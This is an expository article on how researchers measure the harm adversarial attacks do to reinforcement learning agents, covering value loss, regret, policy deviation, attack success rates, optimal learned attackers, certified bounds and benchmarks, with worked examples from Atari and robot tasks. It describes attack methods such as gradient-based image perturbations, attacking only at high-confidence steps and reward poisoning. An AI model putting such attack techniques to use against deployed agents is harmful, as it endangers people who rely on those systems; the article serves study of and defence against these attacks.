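# Measuring the damage that attacks do to reinforcement learning policies

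## What an attack changes and what counts as damage

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing what to do in each situation. Today that rule is usually a neural network, and agents of this type have learned to play video games from the screen image, beaten human champions at Go and steered robots. But a small, deliberate change to a neural network's input can produce a completely different output. In early 2017 two groups of researchers reported that agents playing Atari games share this well-known weakness. Researchers have since also attacked agents through their rewards, training data and physical surroundings.

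Attacks are intentional, which separates their study from the study of accidents. _The Faults in Our π*s_ (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. Even if the car's policy provably avoids collisions, someone who tampers with its sensors may still make it crash. Researchers can measure the damage from such tampering in several ways, and the results can differ greatly for the same attack.

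### The decision process

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. One run from start to finish, such as a game or a delivery trip, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the value of a policy is its average return.

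In symbols, the process has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of choosing $a$ in $s$. For an episode of $H$ decisions the return is

$$G=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,h-1}\,r(s_h,a_h),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$ all rewards count equally, and everything below assumes that unless it mentions a discount.

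The discussion below relies mostly on four more quantities. $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from decision $h$ onwards for an agent that is in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage of the action, $A_h^{\pi}(s,a)=Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)-V_h^{\pi}(s)$, is the expected gain or loss from taking $a$ once instead of following $\pi$. $J(\pi)$ is the value of the policy averaged over the starting states of episodes. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the one with the highest $J$.

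An agent seldom has direct access to the state. It has a camera image or a sensor reading, so *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the state $s$ from the observation $x$. This matters for measurement because an attacker who alters the image changes $x$ but not $s$. If a pedestrian is ten metres from a car, altering the car's camera image doesn't move the pedestrian, and the true reward still depends on the pedestrian's actual position.

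Value describes one fixed policy. An agent that is still learning passes through many, and regret adds up what it loses along the way. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in use during episode $k$, the regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\big).$$

"Regret" has a second use in this literature. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) describes an "adversarial regret" that compares the unperturbed agent's reward with the perturbed agent's after a single episode. Averaged over episodes, this difference is a loss of value, and it doesn't involve learning or the optimal policy.

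### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker can target any part of the loop. Behzadan and Munir illustrate most of these attacks with a self-driving car. An attacker can blind its cameras with a laser, which corrupts the observations. If the car's reward depends on its distance from a destination, a false GPS signal corrupts the reward. Moving obstacles on the road changes the environment, and so changes the states the car will pass through. Tampering with the actuators, the parts that turn a decision into movement, makes the executed action differ from the chosen one. Many agents also learn from a store of past experience, which an intruder can edit. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the network's weights to these targets.

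When an attack happens matters as much as where it enters. Attacking a trained agent does not change its network, so the agent behaves normally again once the attack stops. Poisoning, which is tampering during training, produces a bad policy that remains after the attack ends. Researchers can measure the effect on a trained agent by running the same network with and without the attack. To measure the effect of poisoning, they have to compare networks from two training runs, which would differ somewhat even without an attack because training involves chance. A poisoning result from a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence.

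Poisoning also shows why regret should be measured alongside value. Behzadan and Munir describe an experiment by Han and colleagues on an agent that defends a computer network against malware. The attackers flipped the sign of selected rewards in at most 5% of the experiences at each training step. This impaired training, but the agent still learned the optimal actions given enough time. Testing only the finished agent would have shown no damage, even though the attack had left the network without its best defence for longer.

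An attack on a trained agent's observations can be treated as a change to its policy. Suppose that in state $s$ the attacker always shows the agent some false observation $\nu(s)$. The agent then chooses actions with probabilities $\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid \nu(s))$. Because $\tilde\pi$ is another policy in the same environment with the same reward, a researcher can compare it with $\pi$ directly. The same is true when an attacker uses a fixed rule to swap the agent's actions before they reach the actuators.

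Behzadan and Munir count stealing a policy by copying it as a security threat. But a thief who only watches the agent does not change its behaviour, so none of the quantities below would measure the theft.

### What researchers count

The most direct quantity is policy deviation, or how differently the agent acts under attack. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, the share of changed decisions is enough to measure this. But many policies keep some randomness after training, and counting changed decisions is then misleading, because a policy that picks between two actions with equal probability will make a different choice half the time even without an attack. For these policies, researchers compare the action probabilities instead, for instance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

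Value loss is $J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)$, the value of the unattacked policy minus the value of the attacked one, both computed with the true reward. It measures how much worse the attack makes the system at its job, which is probably what the system's operator would want to know first. Regret measures the harm to performance over a whole period of learning.

An attacker may have a more specific goal than lowering the agent's score, such as making the agent follow a target policy, enter a certain state, or take a certain action on cue. The natural measure is then how fully the attacker achieved that goal, often given as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that some judge counts as successful. An attack can succeed by this measure and still raise the agent's score. Wu and colleagues report an experiment by Hussenot and colleagues in which doctored images made an agent playing the Atari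 game *Space Invaders* follow a policy the attackers had chosen. The agent was trained with DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Under attack, its score rose until it approached the average of Rainbow, a later and stronger algorithm, so its value loss was negative.

Damage figures mean little without a measure of how much the attacker was allowed to change, since an attacker who may replace the entire image can easily do damage. For attacks on images, Behzadan and Munir describe two limits, one on the number of pixels altered at each step and one on how often the attacker may alter a frame. Schott and colleagues give the usual formula for limiting the size of a single alteration, $\lVert x-x'\rVert_p\le\epsilon$, where $x$ is the real input and $x'$ the altered one. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered input values, while the $L_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any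 one of them, so a bound of the same form can permit large changes to a few pixels or slight changes to all of them. Ogunmolu and colleagues, whose proposal Behzadan and Munir describe, combine damage and the size of the alterations in one measure. They penalize the adversary for its disturbances and measure robustness by the level of penalty at which the damage becomes unacceptable.

The last family concerns harm that the reward leaves out. Some systems keep a separate tally of safety violations, called the constraint cost. Schott and colleagues trace this to the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent has to keep the total constraint cost low while increasing the total reward. Value loss ignores the constraint cost. If the reward has no penalty for bumping into people, an attack can make the agent hit people in a corridor without changing the return.

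### A robot with ten decisions

These measures can differ widely, as a small example shows. A robot makes ten decisions per episode, choosing each time to stop or go. It meets the same ten situations in the same order whatever it does. In nine of them, both actions earn a reward of 1. The other is a road crossing with traffic, where stopping earns 1 and going earns −100. The robot's original policy stops at the crossing, so its return is 10.

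Attack A reverses all nine harmless choices but not the choice at the crossing. Attack B reverses only the choice at the crossing.

| | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Policy deviation | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Return | 10 | 10 | −91 |
| Value loss | 0 | 0 | 101 |

Attack A causes nine times as much policy deviation as attack B but no value loss, while attack B's value loss is catastrophic. Both measurements are correct. Policy deviation may well matter to a technician who wants to notice tampering early, because a robot that suddenly does nearly everything differently has probably been tampered with, but it is nearly useless to the people at the crossing.

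Regret includes the reward lost during learning, which the final policy's value loss leaves out. Suppose the same robot is still learning and goes at the crossing in every episode until it has learned to stop. If this normally takes five episodes, its regret is 5 × 101 = 505. If poisoned rewards make it take twenty, the regret is 2,020, of which the attack caused 1,515. The final policy stops at the crossing in both cases, so its value loss is 0.

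### Why one changed action can outweigh nine

An identity with the name of the performance difference lemma accounts for the gap exactly. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002), and gives it in a form for episodes of fixed length. With $\pi$ as the original policy and $\tilde\pi$ as the attacked one, it is

$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s}d_h^{\tilde\pi}(s)\sum_{a}\big(\pi_h(a\mid s)-\tilde\pi_h(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

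The left side is the value loss. On the right, $d_h^{\tilde\pi}(s)$ is the probability that the attacked agent finds itself in state $s$ at decision $h$. The innermost sum compares what the original policy would have earned from that state with what the agent earns if it takes the attacked policy's action there and behaves normally afterwards. When both policies are deterministic, so that $\tilde\pi(s)$ is a single action, the identity shrinks to

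$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s}d_h^{\tilde\pi}(s)\,A_h^{\pi}\big(s,\tilde\pi_h(s)\big).$$

The effect of a changed action is its advantage multiplied by how often the agent reaches the state where it takes that action. Policy deviation, computed over the same states, is nearly the same sum, except that it gives every changed action a weight of one, whatever its consequences.

To prove the lemma, we follow the attacked agent through one episode. On average, the advantage of the action it takes at decision $h$ is the reward it receives, plus the original policy's value in the next state, minus the original policy's value in the present state. When we sum this over all $H$ decisions, the intermediate values cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the attacked agent's total reward minus the original policy's value at the start. Averaged over episodes,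 this difference is $J(\tilde\pi)-J(\pi)$, and changing its sign gives the lemma. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) has the discounted version, where the argument is the same but the result has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front because the state probabilities need rescaling.

The original policy's value at the crossing is 1 and going yields −100, so going has an advantage of −101. The robot reaches the crossing in every episode, so attack B lowers the expected return by 1 × 101 = 101. Each of the nine changes in attack A has an advantage of 0, so attack A does not lower the expected return. If the robot reached the crossing in only one episode out of a hundred, with a harmless tenth decision in the others, attack B would lower the expected return by 1.01.

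The probabilities in the lemma are those of the attacked policy. To see why this matters, suppose the robot in the example first chooses between a corridor, which is harmless throughout, and a street, which ends at the crossing. The original policy takes the corridor, and would stop if it reached the crossing. Changing only the first turn does no damage, because the robot walks down the street and stops. Changing only the behaviour at the crossing does no damage either, because the robot never gets there. Both changes together do damage of 101. A researcher who compared the two policies only in the states that the original robot visits would find the altered first turn, which has an advantage of zero, but would miss the altered decision at the crossing, which kills somebody.

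Some inferences from deviation to value are still valid. If the attacked agent acts exactly as before in every state it reaches, the value loss is zero. The loss also cannot exceed the expected number of changed decisions times the largest loss that any single action can cause. This bound is 101 for attack B, which reaches it, and 909 for attack A, whose actual loss is 0. A small deviation is therefore some evidence of a small loss only when no single action can cause a very large one, and we cannot assume that for cars or robots.

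The lemma also explains why infrequent attacks can be effective. Wu and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues in which attacking an air traffic control agent at selected moments did about as much harm as attacking it far more often. We would expect this wherever a few decisions account for most of the advantage.

Using the lemma in practice requires knowing $Q^{\pi}$. For the robot, this takes a line of arithmetic. For a large system, $Q^{\pi}$ has to be estimated, usually with another neural network, and the estimate's errors carry over into any account of which changed action did the damage. The total loss is easier to get, since a researcher can run both policies and subtract the average returns. The lemma also doesn't cover every attack. It compares two policies in the same environment with the same reward, so if the attacker has altered the transitions and the alteration is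 still in place when the agent acts, the formula omits the part of the loss caused by the altered environment.

Most researchers use the lemma to improve policies, not to study attacks. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that Trust Region Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm with a guarantee of steady improvement, derives from it. To measure harm with the lemma, we only need to put the attacked policy where the improved one would normally go.

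### Baseline, scoring and averaging

To compute any of these measures, a researcher must first decide what to compare the attacked policy with, which environment and reward to use in scoring both, and how to average the results.

Value loss depends on the baseline. If the robot were only half trained and already went at the crossing half the time, its value before the attack would be 9 + ½ × 1 − ½ × 100 = −40.5. Its value after attack B would still be −91, so the value loss would now be 50.5. The same behaviour appears half as damaging because the victim was worse to begin with. The shortfall from the optimal policy is 101 in both cases. Success rates need a baseline too. If an attacker wants the robot to go in the harmless situations and it already does so half the time, a success rate of 50% is no better than without an attack.

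The choice of reward can reverse a result. A poisoner who wants the robot to run the crossing might give it a reward of 200 for doing so. Measured by that reward, the attacked policy has a return of 209, which looks like a great improvement on the old 10. The loss is visible only under the true reward. The evaluation must also use the true environment, or at least the one in which the agent will work, because a policy that learned in an altered simulator may do very well in that simulator.

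Averages can hide rare but severe failures. If attack B succeeds in one episode out of a hundred, the mean return falls from 10 to 8.99, a drop nobody would notice on a noisy system, but the return in the worst one per cent of episodes is −91. Behzadan and Munir mention a criterion from the training of robust agents that fits this case, the conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst few per cent of returns. It reveals rare failures, but a reliable estimate needs many more episodes.

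The percentage of return lost also depends on where the designer set the zero of the reward scale, so percentages from two different environments are hardly comparable. For example, attack B lowers the return from 10 to −91, a fall of 1,010%. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which policy is better, but the return now falls from 110 to 9, a fall of only 92%. The value loss is 101 in both cases.

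### No common standard

Three surveys over seven years found that researchers had not agreed on how to measure the damage from attacks. In 2018 Behzadan and Munir judged the metrics in use to be "generally ad hoc and non-generalizable". Mean return was the only metric the studies shared. Some researchers also counted the steps an attacker needed, others looked for the smallest perturbation that worked, and others reported the share of altered inputs that also fooled a second network.

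A survey by Ilahi and colleagues, which first appeared in 2020, describes some proposed measures. Kiourti and colleagues had suggested three: the gap in performance, the percentage of decisions in which the victim takes the attacker's action, and the number of consecutive states that an attacker must alter before the agent fails completely. Behzadan and Hsu had defined an agent's resilience as the smallest number of perturbations that causes the greatest possible drop in return. But the procedure for measuring resilience, as the survey describes it, ends with an average return rather than a number of perturbations. Ilahi and colleagues considered the proposals incomplete but thought they might serve as a starting point for further work.

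In October 2025, Wu and colleagues still found no unified standard for evaluation. They write that most studies test particular attacks in their own settings and focus on performance, paying too little attention to safety constraints, computing requirements and the demands of acting in real time.

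## Atari agents shown altered images: damage as lost score

Every Atari game keeps a score, so the first researchers in this field measured damage as the drop in an agent's average score under attack. This drop is an estimate of value loss, and it is still the default measure for attacks on a trained agent's observations.

### The experiments of 2017

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, Trust Region Policy Optimization and A3C, which runs several learners in parallel. For each game and algorithm, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and kept no more than the best three. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

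Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, came from work on image classifiers. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening it would make the network's preferred action less likely, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\eta$ is the alteration, and $L(x)$ is a loss that grows as the preferred action becomes less probable.

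Brightness ran from 0 to 1, and in many cases an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the average return by half or more. That shift is about a quarter of one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, so saving the altered image in such a file restores the original. An attacker would therefore need access to the numbers just before they enter the network, and couldn't carry out this attack by changing only what appears on the screen. The lost score measures a weakness of the network more than a risk from someone who can only change what a camera sees.

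For the same total alteration, changing a few pixels by a large amount did more damage than changing all of them slightly. Attackers who could not see the victim's network computed the alterations on another network trained for the same game. These alterations did less damage, but the loss of score was still significant in most games.

A month later, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked how many steps an attacker needs to touch. In Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far away and loses the point when the ball is close to the paddle. Lin and colleagues therefore attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. Their test was

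$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)\ \ge\ \beta,$$

where a higher threshold $\beta$ means fewer attacks. At each chosen step they altered the image so as to push the agent towards its least preferred action. They plotted the return against the share of steps attacked for DQN and A3C agents in five games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them.

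The quantity $c(s)$ measures how confident the network is, and is an easily computed proxy for the advantage in the performance difference lemma. The two should roughly agree in a well-trained agent. But if $c(s)$ is low in a state where a wrong action would do serious damage, the attacker will not attack there.

Lin and colleagues also lured agents towards target game states. They succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games when the target was less than 40 steps ahead. They picked the targets at random, so an agent could reach one without losing points.

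Stronger training algorithms have replaced the ones used in both experiments, and the experiments' percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But later researchers kept the two quantities that the experiments reported, the drop in return and the share of steps attacked, and some have tried to combine them.

### One number for effect and effort

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent to decide when to attack another. To train the attacker and compare it with others, they needed a single score that rises with the damage and falls with the number of steps attacked. They illustrated the score with three attacks on a Pong agent. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the return is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it lies between −21 and +21.

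| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under attack | −9.38 | −8.69 | −11.44 |
| Share of steps attacked | 56% | 15% | 4% |
| Attacked steps on which the action changed | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Short-term part | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Long-term part | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Combined score | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Let $p$ be the share of attacked steps on which the agent's action changed, $q$ the share of all steps attacked, and $G$ the return under attack. The combined score is

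$$C=\alpha\,(p-q)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{G_{\max}-G}{G_{\max}-G_{\min}},$$

and Li and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.5. For attack 1, the short-term part is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 and the long-term part is (21 + 9.38)/42 = 0.72, with an average of 0.58. The other two columns check in the same way. The only mismatch is that the formulas as printed round down, while the long-term part of attack 2, 0.707, appears in the table as 0.71.

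By return alone, attack 3 harms the agent most, followed by attack 1 and then attack 2. The combined score ranks attack 2 above attack 1 because attack 2 attacks far fewer steps. This ranking depends little on the weight $\alpha$. Attack 3 comes first at any weight because it is the best on both parts of the score. Attacks 1 and 2 change places only when $\alpha$ falls below about 0.04, because they leave the agent with almost equal returns.

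At equal weights, each percentage point of steps left alone counts as much as 0.42 points of Pong, so attacking 15% of steps instead of 56% counts as much as about 17 points. Another attack that touches 15% of steps and leaves the agent winning by 7.84 would therefore get 0.58, the same as attack 1, under which the agent loses by more than nine. Few people who rely on the agent would call these two attacks equally harmful.

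An attack that does no damage can also get a combined score of about 0.5. If it changes the agent's action only once in a long game, the short-term part is almost 1, and if the agent still gets a perfect result, the long-term part is 0. This casts doubt on a claim by Li and colleagues, who moved their trained attackers to new games, got scores of around 0.5 in many cases, and took this as a sign that the skill partly carries over. Readers would need to see the two parts separately to tell whether it does.

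Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a combined score on an explicit assumption about detection. His agents use a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which stages of a task are complete. The attacks falsify the signals that tell it what has happened. With $F$ as the share of episodes the agent fails and $T$ as the share of signals the attacker tampers with, his Impact Score is

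$$I=\frac{\alpha\sqrt{F}}{T+\alpha}.$$

Nodari set $\alpha$ to 0.5 by assuming that tampering with 20% of the signals gives an even chance of detection. On that assumption, an undetectable attack that succeeds half the time should be about as good as one that always succeeds but tampers with 20% of the signals, and the formula gives 0.71 for both. He calls the assumption arbitrary. If tampering with 10% of the signals were enough for an even chance of detection, $\alpha$ would be about 0.25, and if it took 40%, $\alpha$ would be about 1.

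The choice of weight determines which attack looks best. Nodari exposed agents in a grid world to increasing amounts of random false signals. The table gives the failure rates and Impact Scores he found at the five highest noise levels, along with the scores recomputed for the two other weights.

| Signals falsified | Episodes failed | Score, α = 0.25 | Score, α = 0.5 (Nodari) | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
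| 10% | 15.8% | 0.284 | 0.331 | 0.361 |
| 20% | 28.1% | **0.295** | 0.379 | 0.442 |
| 30% | 38.7% | 0.283 | **0.389** | 0.478 |
| 40% | 46.9% | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.489 |
| 50% | 54.8% | 0.247 | 0.370 | **0.494** |

The failure rate rises with each row of the table. The attack with the best score uses 20%, 30% or 50% noise, depending on the weight chosen, which is a guess about an unspecified detector. Reporting the failure rate and the tampering rate side by side avoids this guess and lets readers who know their detector choose their own weight.

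### Why a measured drop is only a lower bound

A drop in return shows what one attack did. An operator would want to know the most that any attack of the same size could do. If $\tilde\pi_\nu$ is the policy that results from an observation attack $\nu$, and $N$ is the set of attacks within the allowed limit, then for every $\nu$ in $N$

$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi_\nu)\ \le\ \max_{\nu'\in N}\big[J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi_{\nu'})\big].$$

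Apart from sampling error, a measured loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A small loss may mean that the policy is robust or only that the attack was weak, and it is impossible to tell which from the loss alone.

Li and colleagues retrained their agents to withstand attack, using images altered by PGD, a method that repeats the gradient step of Huang and colleagues several times. After the retraining, the agent for the game Fishing Derby scored 31.34 without an attack. It lost just over one point under PGD, scoring 30.06, but lost 21 points under the method of Carlini and Wagner, scoring 10.31. Before the retraining, the Carlini and Wagner attack had the lowest combined score of the three methods in this game, so anyone who had dropped it from the tests as too weak would have missed most of the damage.

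Trying several attacks helps, but attacks that treat each step separately all fail to plan ahead. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call them myopic in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. They prevent the agent from taking the best action at the present step, while the strongest attacker may lead it towards a trap several steps away.

The robot that chooses between a corridor and a street is an example of this. Its original policy would stop safely at the crossing at the end of the street, so both turns have the same $Q^\pi$. A myopic attacker who looks for the action with the lowest $Q^\pi$ therefore has no reason to alter the first turn. An attacker who plans ahead will send the robot down the street in order to attack again at the crossing. The myopic attack does 0 damage, while the planned attack does 101.

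### Attackers that solve their own decision problem

Planning ahead is what reinforcement learning is for, so researchers turned it on the attacker's problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the theory. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process is an ordinary decision process with one addition, a set $B(s)$ of false observations that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own, in which the actions are the false observations and the reward is the victim's loss. The victim's value under the strongest attack satisfies

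$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

If the discount $\gamma$ is below 1, repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $\tilde V$ converges to the exact answer. In a small environment, a researcher can therefore compute the worst case instead of searching for it.

Zhang and colleagues also give a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing under the strongest attack. A policy that acts at random is unaffected by the attack and earns more. The ranking of agents by normal score can therefore be reversed under attack.

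McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to attackers who can also change the true state, the executed action or the reward. They split each time step into four parts, one for each thing the attacker might alter, and obtained another Markov decision process that standard methods can solve.

The demonstration uses a grid of ten by ten cells. The victim has 20 steps, gains 1 for each step at the goal, and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. Its best policy has a value of 3. The attacker can act only in two corners of the grid. The optimal attack on what the victim perceives lowers the value to −100, a loss of 103. The optimal attack on its actions lowers it to −160, a loss of 163, and the optimal attack on the true state lowers it to 0, a loss of only 3. These are the exact worst cases for each type of attack. Their order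 would have been hard to guess, since moving the victim at will seems the greatest power of the three.

The same study describes a defence in which the victim, given the locations of the unsafe corners, takes a route between them and still earns 3 under the strongest attack. This policy loses nothing to the attack, although it has the same normal value as the policy that had large losses.

Exact solutions are infeasible for Atari. Computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states and observations, but the number of possible screen images is enormous. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead trains a neural network as the attacker, then alternates between improving the attacker against a fixed agent and improving the agent against a fixed attacker.

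An attacker of this type has to learn to produce an entire false observation at every step. For the Atari agents of 2017, an observation is four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Sun and colleagues split the attacker into two parts. A learned "director" decides how the victim's action probabilities should change, which in Atari involves at most 18 actions. An "actor" then uses the victim's own network to find the image that shifts those probabilities furthest in the chosen direction. Sun and colleagues prove that shifting the probabilities as far as possible in the right direction is always enough for a worst-case attack. In their tests on Atari games and simulated robots, this method did more damage than all the earlier attacks they tried.

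These attackers are called "optimal" because they try to find the best attack, but they may not find it. The director is itself a reinforcement learning agent, so its training may stall at a mediocre attack. The loss it causes is only a lower bound on the damage the best attack could do, though a tighter one than the loss from a myopic attack.

### Bounds from the other side

To be sure that no attack can do worse, a researcher needs an upper bound on the loss, or equivalently a lower bound on the return. Zhang and colleagues derive one from policy deviation. They measure deviation by total variation distance, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. Their theorem is

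$$\max_s\big[V^{\pi}(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\ \le\ 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\ \max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. If no permitted false observation can change the action probabilities much, then no permitted attack can cost much.

The bound holds for every attack within the limit, including ones not yet invented, but it is very loose. With a common discount of 0.99, the distance is multiplied by about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. All values lie between −100 and +100 times $R_{\max}$, so no loss can exceed 200 times $R_{\max}$, and the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 1% in every state. For an agent that always takes the same action in the same state, the distance is either 0 or 1. If the attacker can change the agent's action in a single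 state, the bound rises to about a hundred times the greatest possible loss, even if the change is harmless.

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem differently, adding a penalty on policy deviation during training. The penalty makes agents more robust in practice, whether or not the theorem's guarantee is strong enough to be useful. They also reverse the idea to create an attack that changes the agent's actions as much as possible, which researchers have since tried on robots with safety limits.

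*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies networks with some of their weights removed, still uses the same framework. It defines the robustness gap as the value without an attack minus the value under the optimal attack. A policy that ignores its observations has a gap of zero because false images can't change its actions, but it may still be useless. A gap of this kind therefore needs to be reported alongside the normal return.

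Two methods published in 2022 certify a minimum return for a particular agent. CROP adds random noise to the observations, which partly masks small alterations by an attacker. One version bounds the expected return, or a chosen percentile of returns, over whole episodes. Another checks at each step whether the attacker could change the action. If it cannot rule this out, it follows every action the agent might take and uses the lowest return it finds.

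A simplified calculation gives an idea of how loose a bound for whole episodes can be. Suppose that the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, and that the attacker can shift the input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. The expected return can then fall by at most

$$(G_{\max}-G_{\min})\Big[2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt H}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big],$$

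where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tiny alteration of Huang and colleagues, 0.001 on each of 28,224 values, has a Euclidean size of 0.168. To limit the guaranteed loss in a Pong game of 1,000 steps to about 5 of the 42 points, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 17, on pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. No agent could play through that. With a more bearable noise of 0.1, the same guarantee covers only alterations 168 times smaller. It also applies to the agent that plays with the noise, which may score lower than the original even when nobody attacks.

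COPA offers a comparable guarantee against poisoned training data. It divides the recorded episodes into separate groups, trains a policy on each, and lets the policies vote on every action. An inserted episode can corrupt only one vote. If 35 of 50 policies vote to stop and 15 to go, nine inserted episodes cannot change the decision, because the vote would still be 26 to 24. To certify a return, the method has to follow every branch where enough corrupted votes could change an action. The number of branches can grow quickly in long episodes, and the lowest return among them may be far below what a real attacker could cause. Each policy also learns from only a fraction of the data, which may make the agent weaker even without an attack.

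The true worst-case damage lies between the damage from the best known attack and the certified bound. When these two values are far apart, we cannot tell from them alone whether stronger attacks exist or the bound is loose.

### Comparing games and averaging episodes

A loss of 20 points is severe in Pong but trivial in Seaquest, where the unattacked agent of Li and colleagues scores 1,177.5. Researchers therefore rescale scores before comparing games. Dividing the loss by the range of possible scores works for Pong, which has a natural minimum and maximum, but Seaquest has no comparable maximum. With the minimum set at 0, the unattacked Seaquest agent would appear to have lost 41% of the range if we set the maximum at 2,000, and 88% if we set it at 10,000. A better scale assigns 0 to an agent that acts at random and 1 to the unattacked agent. The attacked agent's score on this scale is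 the share of learned skill that survives the attack, and a negative score means that it plays worse than chance.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) is a shared benchmark that doesn't include Atari. Its agents land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a simulated highway, and they learned with DQN or one of two widely used later algorithms, PPO and SAC. Mohan and colleagues ran each combination of agent, attack and defence at five limits on the size of the alteration, from 0 to 0.05. They plotted return against this limit and divided the area under the curve by the area for the same agent without an attack or defence, so a result of 1 means no loss.

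Averaging over attack sizes avoids reporting only the most favorable one, but it can hide a collapse at the largest size. With the usual trapezoid rule, the largest alteration counts for a quarter of the area, so an agent that keeps its full return up to 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 would get 0.75.

The benchmark confirms that the measured damage depends heavily on the choice of attack. The SAC agent in the landing task scores 0.967 under the fast gradient sign method and 0.590 under PGD, so a test with only the first method would have found a loss of 3% when at least 41% was possible. The DQN agent in the same task scores lower under the fast gradient sign method (0.793) than under PGD (0.848). Neither attack is reliably stronger, so the lower score for each agent is the better estimate of its weakness.

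In other entries, a weak baseline makes the ratio misleading. The PPO agent in the landing task has ratios between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, as if the attacks had helped it. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the agent plays little better than chance and small disturbances sometimes improve its return. With one defence, the same agent's ratio is about −16.6, partly because the denominator is so small. In the highway task, the PPO agent's ratio is exactly 1.000 under all three attacks and with every defence in the table. The most likely explanation is that it does much the same thing whatever it observes.

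Each result, at every attack size, comes from three random seeds with 40 episodes each. That is far more than the ten episodes used in 2017, but the seeds vary only the episodes, not the training. A second network trained in the same way might be much easier or harder to attack. Nodari had this problem in one of his grid worlds, where only one of the ten basic agents he trained learned a policy good enough to test. As he points out, all his later results for that type of agent in that world describe a single network.

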